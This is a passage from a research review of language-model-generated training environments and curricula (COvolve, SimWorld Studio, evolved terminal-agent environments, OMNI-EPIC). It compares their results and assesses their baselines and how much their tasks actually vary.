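| Maze with one door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
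| Driving in a second town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

On the mazes, the equilibrium does no better than the newest policy. It does better in the second town, but the difference is small compared with the variation between two runs. Keeping every old policy and choosing each equally often clearly works badly.

Sygkounas and colleagues describe these tests as much simpler than the levels COvolve had produced, with at most one locked door, and chose them to have the same task structure. The successes therefore show that the programs didn't depend on particular layouts. At every step, the best maze program runs A*, a standard search algorithm for finding short routes, over the agent's position and direction, the key it holds and the doors that are open. A program like this can in principle solve any such maze, just as ACCEL's maze agents could do well by always following one wall. In MiniGrid, then,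 one planner covers the whole collection of levels, as critics of such benchmarks would expect.

The driving program looks more like a collection of skills. It has separate routines for stopping at lights, telling a parked car from one waiting in traffic, and overtaking when the opposite lane is clear.

Writing levels as code didn't widen the range of tasks in COvolve, because the model's prompts ruled that out. The PyGame prompt encourages new difficulties "as long as the task remains the same" and forbids keys, doors and colours. The maze prompt allows at most six doors. In the driving prompt, the car always follows the same loop. None of the tests used a different kind of task.

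GPT-5.2 consistently failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest level directly, without the intermediate levels, so a curriculum helps even when nobody trains a network. Two standard reinforcement learning methods succeeded in 12% and 68.5% of attempts on the starting maze, and neither ever succeeded on two later mazes. This comparison favours GPT-5.2, which had already learned about A* and door keys, while the networks those methods trained started from random weights.

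How well the approach works may also depend on the domain. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that policies written by a language model matched or beat standard methods on grid worlds and point mazes, but did worse on simulated robots that need fine control of their joints. COvolve's mazes and obstacle fields resemble the tasks where these policies did well, while POET's walker is closer to the simulated robots.

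### SimWorld Studio: rich scenes on a scale of difficulty

*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) introduces a platform where a coding agent, SimCoder, builds three-dimensional city scenes in Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games. SimCoder is a language model with tools for placing and moving objects. After each change, one checker tests for colliding or floating objects, and at intervals a vision-language model compares screenshots with the request. In one example, SimCoder built a maze out of shipping containers. The first checker found five collisions, and the vision-language model scored the scene one out of five because it had no clear path. SimCoder removed the surplus containers and saved the procedure for later.

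These checks handle broken programs quite well. On nine test scenes, a language model without the platform's tools scored 0.16 out of 1 for quality. The tools raised the score to 0.45, the checks added 0.10, and the saved procedures added another 0.21.

The trained agents are also language models, from the Qwen family. They have to walk to a given point or find a given kind of object. Their weights stay fixed, and they learn by adding notes to a memory that they consult on later attempts. With 1,200 practice episodes for each type of task, the 27-billion-weight model's success rate on unfamiliar episodes rose from 20% to 27% for reaching a point, and from 23% to 32% for finding an object.

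The team then varied the number of training scenes from one to 30 while keeping the total at 200 episodes, and the same model's success rate rose by 5.5 percentage points. Because the amount of practice stayed the same, this is a rare direct measurement of the effect of generated variety on learning. The gain is modest, and the test episodes involved the same kind of navigation as in training.

The co-evolution experiment adapts the scenes to the agent. The team defined eight levels of difficulty by the length of the path and the density of obstacles. SimCoder generates a batch of episodes at one level. The agent attempts them and turns its failures into short rules, such as turning round first if the goal lies behind it. When its success rate passes a threshold, SimCoder moves up a level. On a separate navigation benchmark, the agent, a Qwen model with nine billion weights, succeeded as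 follows:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Fixed difficulty (level 3 throughout) | 72% |
| Difficulty that rises with success | 90% |

The team measures its main gain of 18 points against a version with fixed difficulty, which is a weak baseline because an agent that practises only on fairly easy levels will learn little about hard ones. The team also ran a version with random difficulty, which would be the fairer comparison. Gilewicz and colleagues had already found that a rule similar to the team's, which raises and lowers difficulty according to success, was among the best curricula for walking robots.

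The design also weakens the advantage of writing environments as code. SimCoder can build a medieval village or a container yard, but in this experiment the agent's progress affects only path length and obstacle density, combined into a single scale. The experiment therefore varies only parameters, and fewer of them than POET did in 2019. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that match difficulty to the agent from methods that widen the range of environments. SimWorld Studio's scene generator can widen the range, but its co-evolution loop only adjusts the difficulty.

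### Evolved environments for terminal agents

Some agents work in a computer terminal, typing commands to edit files or repair software. An environment for them consists of an instruction, a simulated computer with its files, and a set of tests that check whether the agent has finished. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) made such environments progressively harder, much as POET does with its courses, except that the agent in training plays no part in writing them.

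They regard a solution as a sequence of scenarios (the situations the agent finds itself in) and skills (what it does there), and define its difficulty as

D = the sum over all steps of [ −log p(scenario) − log p(skill, given the scenario) ]

where each p measures how common the scenario or skill is in the world at large. An example with logarithms to base 2 makes the formula easier to read. Suppose a solution has three steps, each with a scenario of probability 1/2 and a skill of probability 1/4. Each step then contributes 1 + 2 = 3, and D is 9. Replacing one skill with a rarer one, of probability 1/32, raises D to 12. So does adding a fourth step like the others. The formula therefore gives three ways to make an environment harder: an unusual scenario, a rare skill or a longer solution.

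One language model changes the sequence in one of these three ways, another reviews the plan, and a third edits the environment. The result has to pass three checks:

- A reference solution must pass the tests.
- An empty solution must fail them.
- The environment must meet a list of quality standards.

The team extended the list whenever human reviewers found a fault it didn't cover. These precautions seem necessary, because only 127 of the 47,678 existing terminal environments that Fan and colleagues collected met their standards for quality, solvability and difficulty. They added newly written environments to make a balanced set of 500, then evolved a line of 15 generations from each.

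The success rates of three strong models fell to zero before the fifteenth generation when the editing was at medium or maximum strength. With the gentlest editing, they fluctuated, apparently because successive edits sometimes undid one another. Adding steps lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate the most, by 7.1 points in one generation, compared with 4.7 for a new scenario and 4.0 for a new skill.

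In training, the agent starts each line at its earliest generation and makes eight attempts at an environment. It moves on only when at least seven succeed. The learning method compares attempts at the same environment, so the agent learns nothing when all eight succeed or all eight fail. The learnability score in Kinetix works on the same principle.

Fan and colleagues compared this with two other ways of creating harder environments, keeping the total number of environments the same. One took environments that the agent had failed and merged them into larger ones. The other, which they call co-evolution, analysed the agent's failures every 50 training steps and wrote new environments to target its weaknesses. The table shows each method's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard terminal tasks that the agents hadn't trained on. The starting scores are calculated from the reported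 gains of 14.4 and 18.0 points.

| Training environments | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1% | 46.9% |
| Merged | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Written around the agent's weaknesses | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Evolved in advance | 71.5% | 64.9% |

This result goes against an assumption behind most of POET's descendants, that the generator should respond to the agent. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines co-evolution as a process in which both sides change and keep putting pressure on each other. Under that definition, Fan and colleagues' best method isn't co-evolution, since the agent's only influence is on when it meets each environment.

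The rival methods may have been weaker than they could have been. The version that targeted weaknesses could rewrite its environments only about three times after the start of its 200 training steps, whereas POET makes new courses throughout a run. The best score for each method is also the highest of many benchmark checks the team made during training. This inflates all the scores, though probably not by enough to explain gaps of nine or ten points.

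The benchmark covers many kinds of computer work, so the gain is good evidence that skills carried over to unfamiliar tasks. But all the tasks take place in a terminal, and Fan and colleagues leave other settings, such as graphical interfaces, to future work. They measured how each of the three kinds of edit affects difficulty but didn't train agents on each kind separately, so it remains unclear how much of the gain came from new skills and scenarios and how much from longer tasks.

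### Does the generator's training data set a new limit?

Python can express any environment, but a language model is more likely to write programs that resemble what people have written. OMNI-EPIC's tasks include football, bridges, tidying up and rescuing someone from a building, all of which are familiar from games and robotics. The range of environments may now be limited by the model's training data rather than by a list of parameters.

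Faldor and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the generated environments resemble ones in that data. They reply that such environments would still be useful, that they searched online and couldn't find the same ones, and that longer runs could keep producing new ones as the archive of discoveries grows. The search is evidence against copying, but a system could keep combining familiar ideas without copying any. The suggestion about longer runs is plausible but untested, since a run with training produced only about two dozen tasks. It took some 20,000 iterations to see that the original POET had levelled off.

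The quality of the generated environments depends on the model. When Sygkounas and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4.1, COvolve produced simpler levels and weaker policies. In SimWorld Studio, the average score for building a scene from a text description rose from 0.36 with the smallest model to 0.77 with Claude Opus 4.6. If the limit lies in the model, it should ease as models improve, unlike the limit set by a fixed list of obstacle settings.

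The results on terminal agents also suggest that a model can write environments that it can't yet solve. Claude Opus 5 wrote the environments for Fan and colleagues' training comparison, yet its own success rate on evolved environments fell to zero. Every environment had to come with a working solution, so the failures weren't due to impossible tasks. Writing a hard problem together with its answer can be easier than solving it without the answer. However, Fan and colleagues' measure of difficulty depends on how common things are in the world's knowledge, which they propose to estimate by searching the web. The measure therefore favours rare things that people have already described, and it can't be used to identify a skill that nobody has described.

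At present, OMNI-EPIC's main practical limits are its simulator and its robot. Its programs all use PyBullet, and Faldor and colleagues accept that this alone prevents Darwin Completeness. They suggest letting the model modify the simulator or write a new one. The robot has only six actions, so no program can teach it to grasp. In the terms of Zhang, Kong and colleagues' environment scaling, OMNI-EPIC adds many tasks but makes far fewer changes to the underlying rules.

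### Varied descriptions and varied skills

The other objection is that a language model judges whether two tasks differ by comparing their descriptions, and tasks with different descriptions may require the same skill. Li and colleagues, surveying environments for language-model agents, find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done too little research on how to evaluate diversity, complexity and realism.

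| System | What varies | What stays fixed | What the agents faced in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-EPIC | Layout, moving objects, goal, reward | Robot, actions, simulator | Only the task each agent trained on |
| COvolve | Layout, obstacles, behaviour of traffic | Goal and actions within each domain | Simpler mazes, a second town |
| SimWorld Studio | Scenery, path length, obstacles | Agent's controls, navigation goals | Navigation in other city scenes |
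| Evolved terminal environments | Instruction, files, tests, required skills | Terminal interface | Unfamiliar terminal tasks |

OMNI-EPIC varies the most among the simulated worlds. By Yu and colleagues' criterion, many of its tasks differ in kind, since no continuous parameter connects kicking a ball into a goal with crossing a sliding bridge. But its agents provide the least evidence of general skill. Each is a specialist, and Faldor and colleagues say they report no evidence of generalisation across tasks because it wasn't the focus of their work.

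Researchers could test whether these tasks teach different skills by running every existing agent on every other task, as Wang and colleagues did for 80 of POET's courses. If the agent that fetches a brick also fetches things in other rooms, several of the language model's supposedly different tasks require the same skill. If it fails, changing the colours and positions of the objects in its own scene would help to show whether it had overfitted to that scene.

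Faldor and colleagues propose training a single policy on all the generated tasks. To show that the variety itself matters, they would need to give a second policy the same amount of training on variations of one task, then compare the two on test tasks that no language model wrote for either policy.
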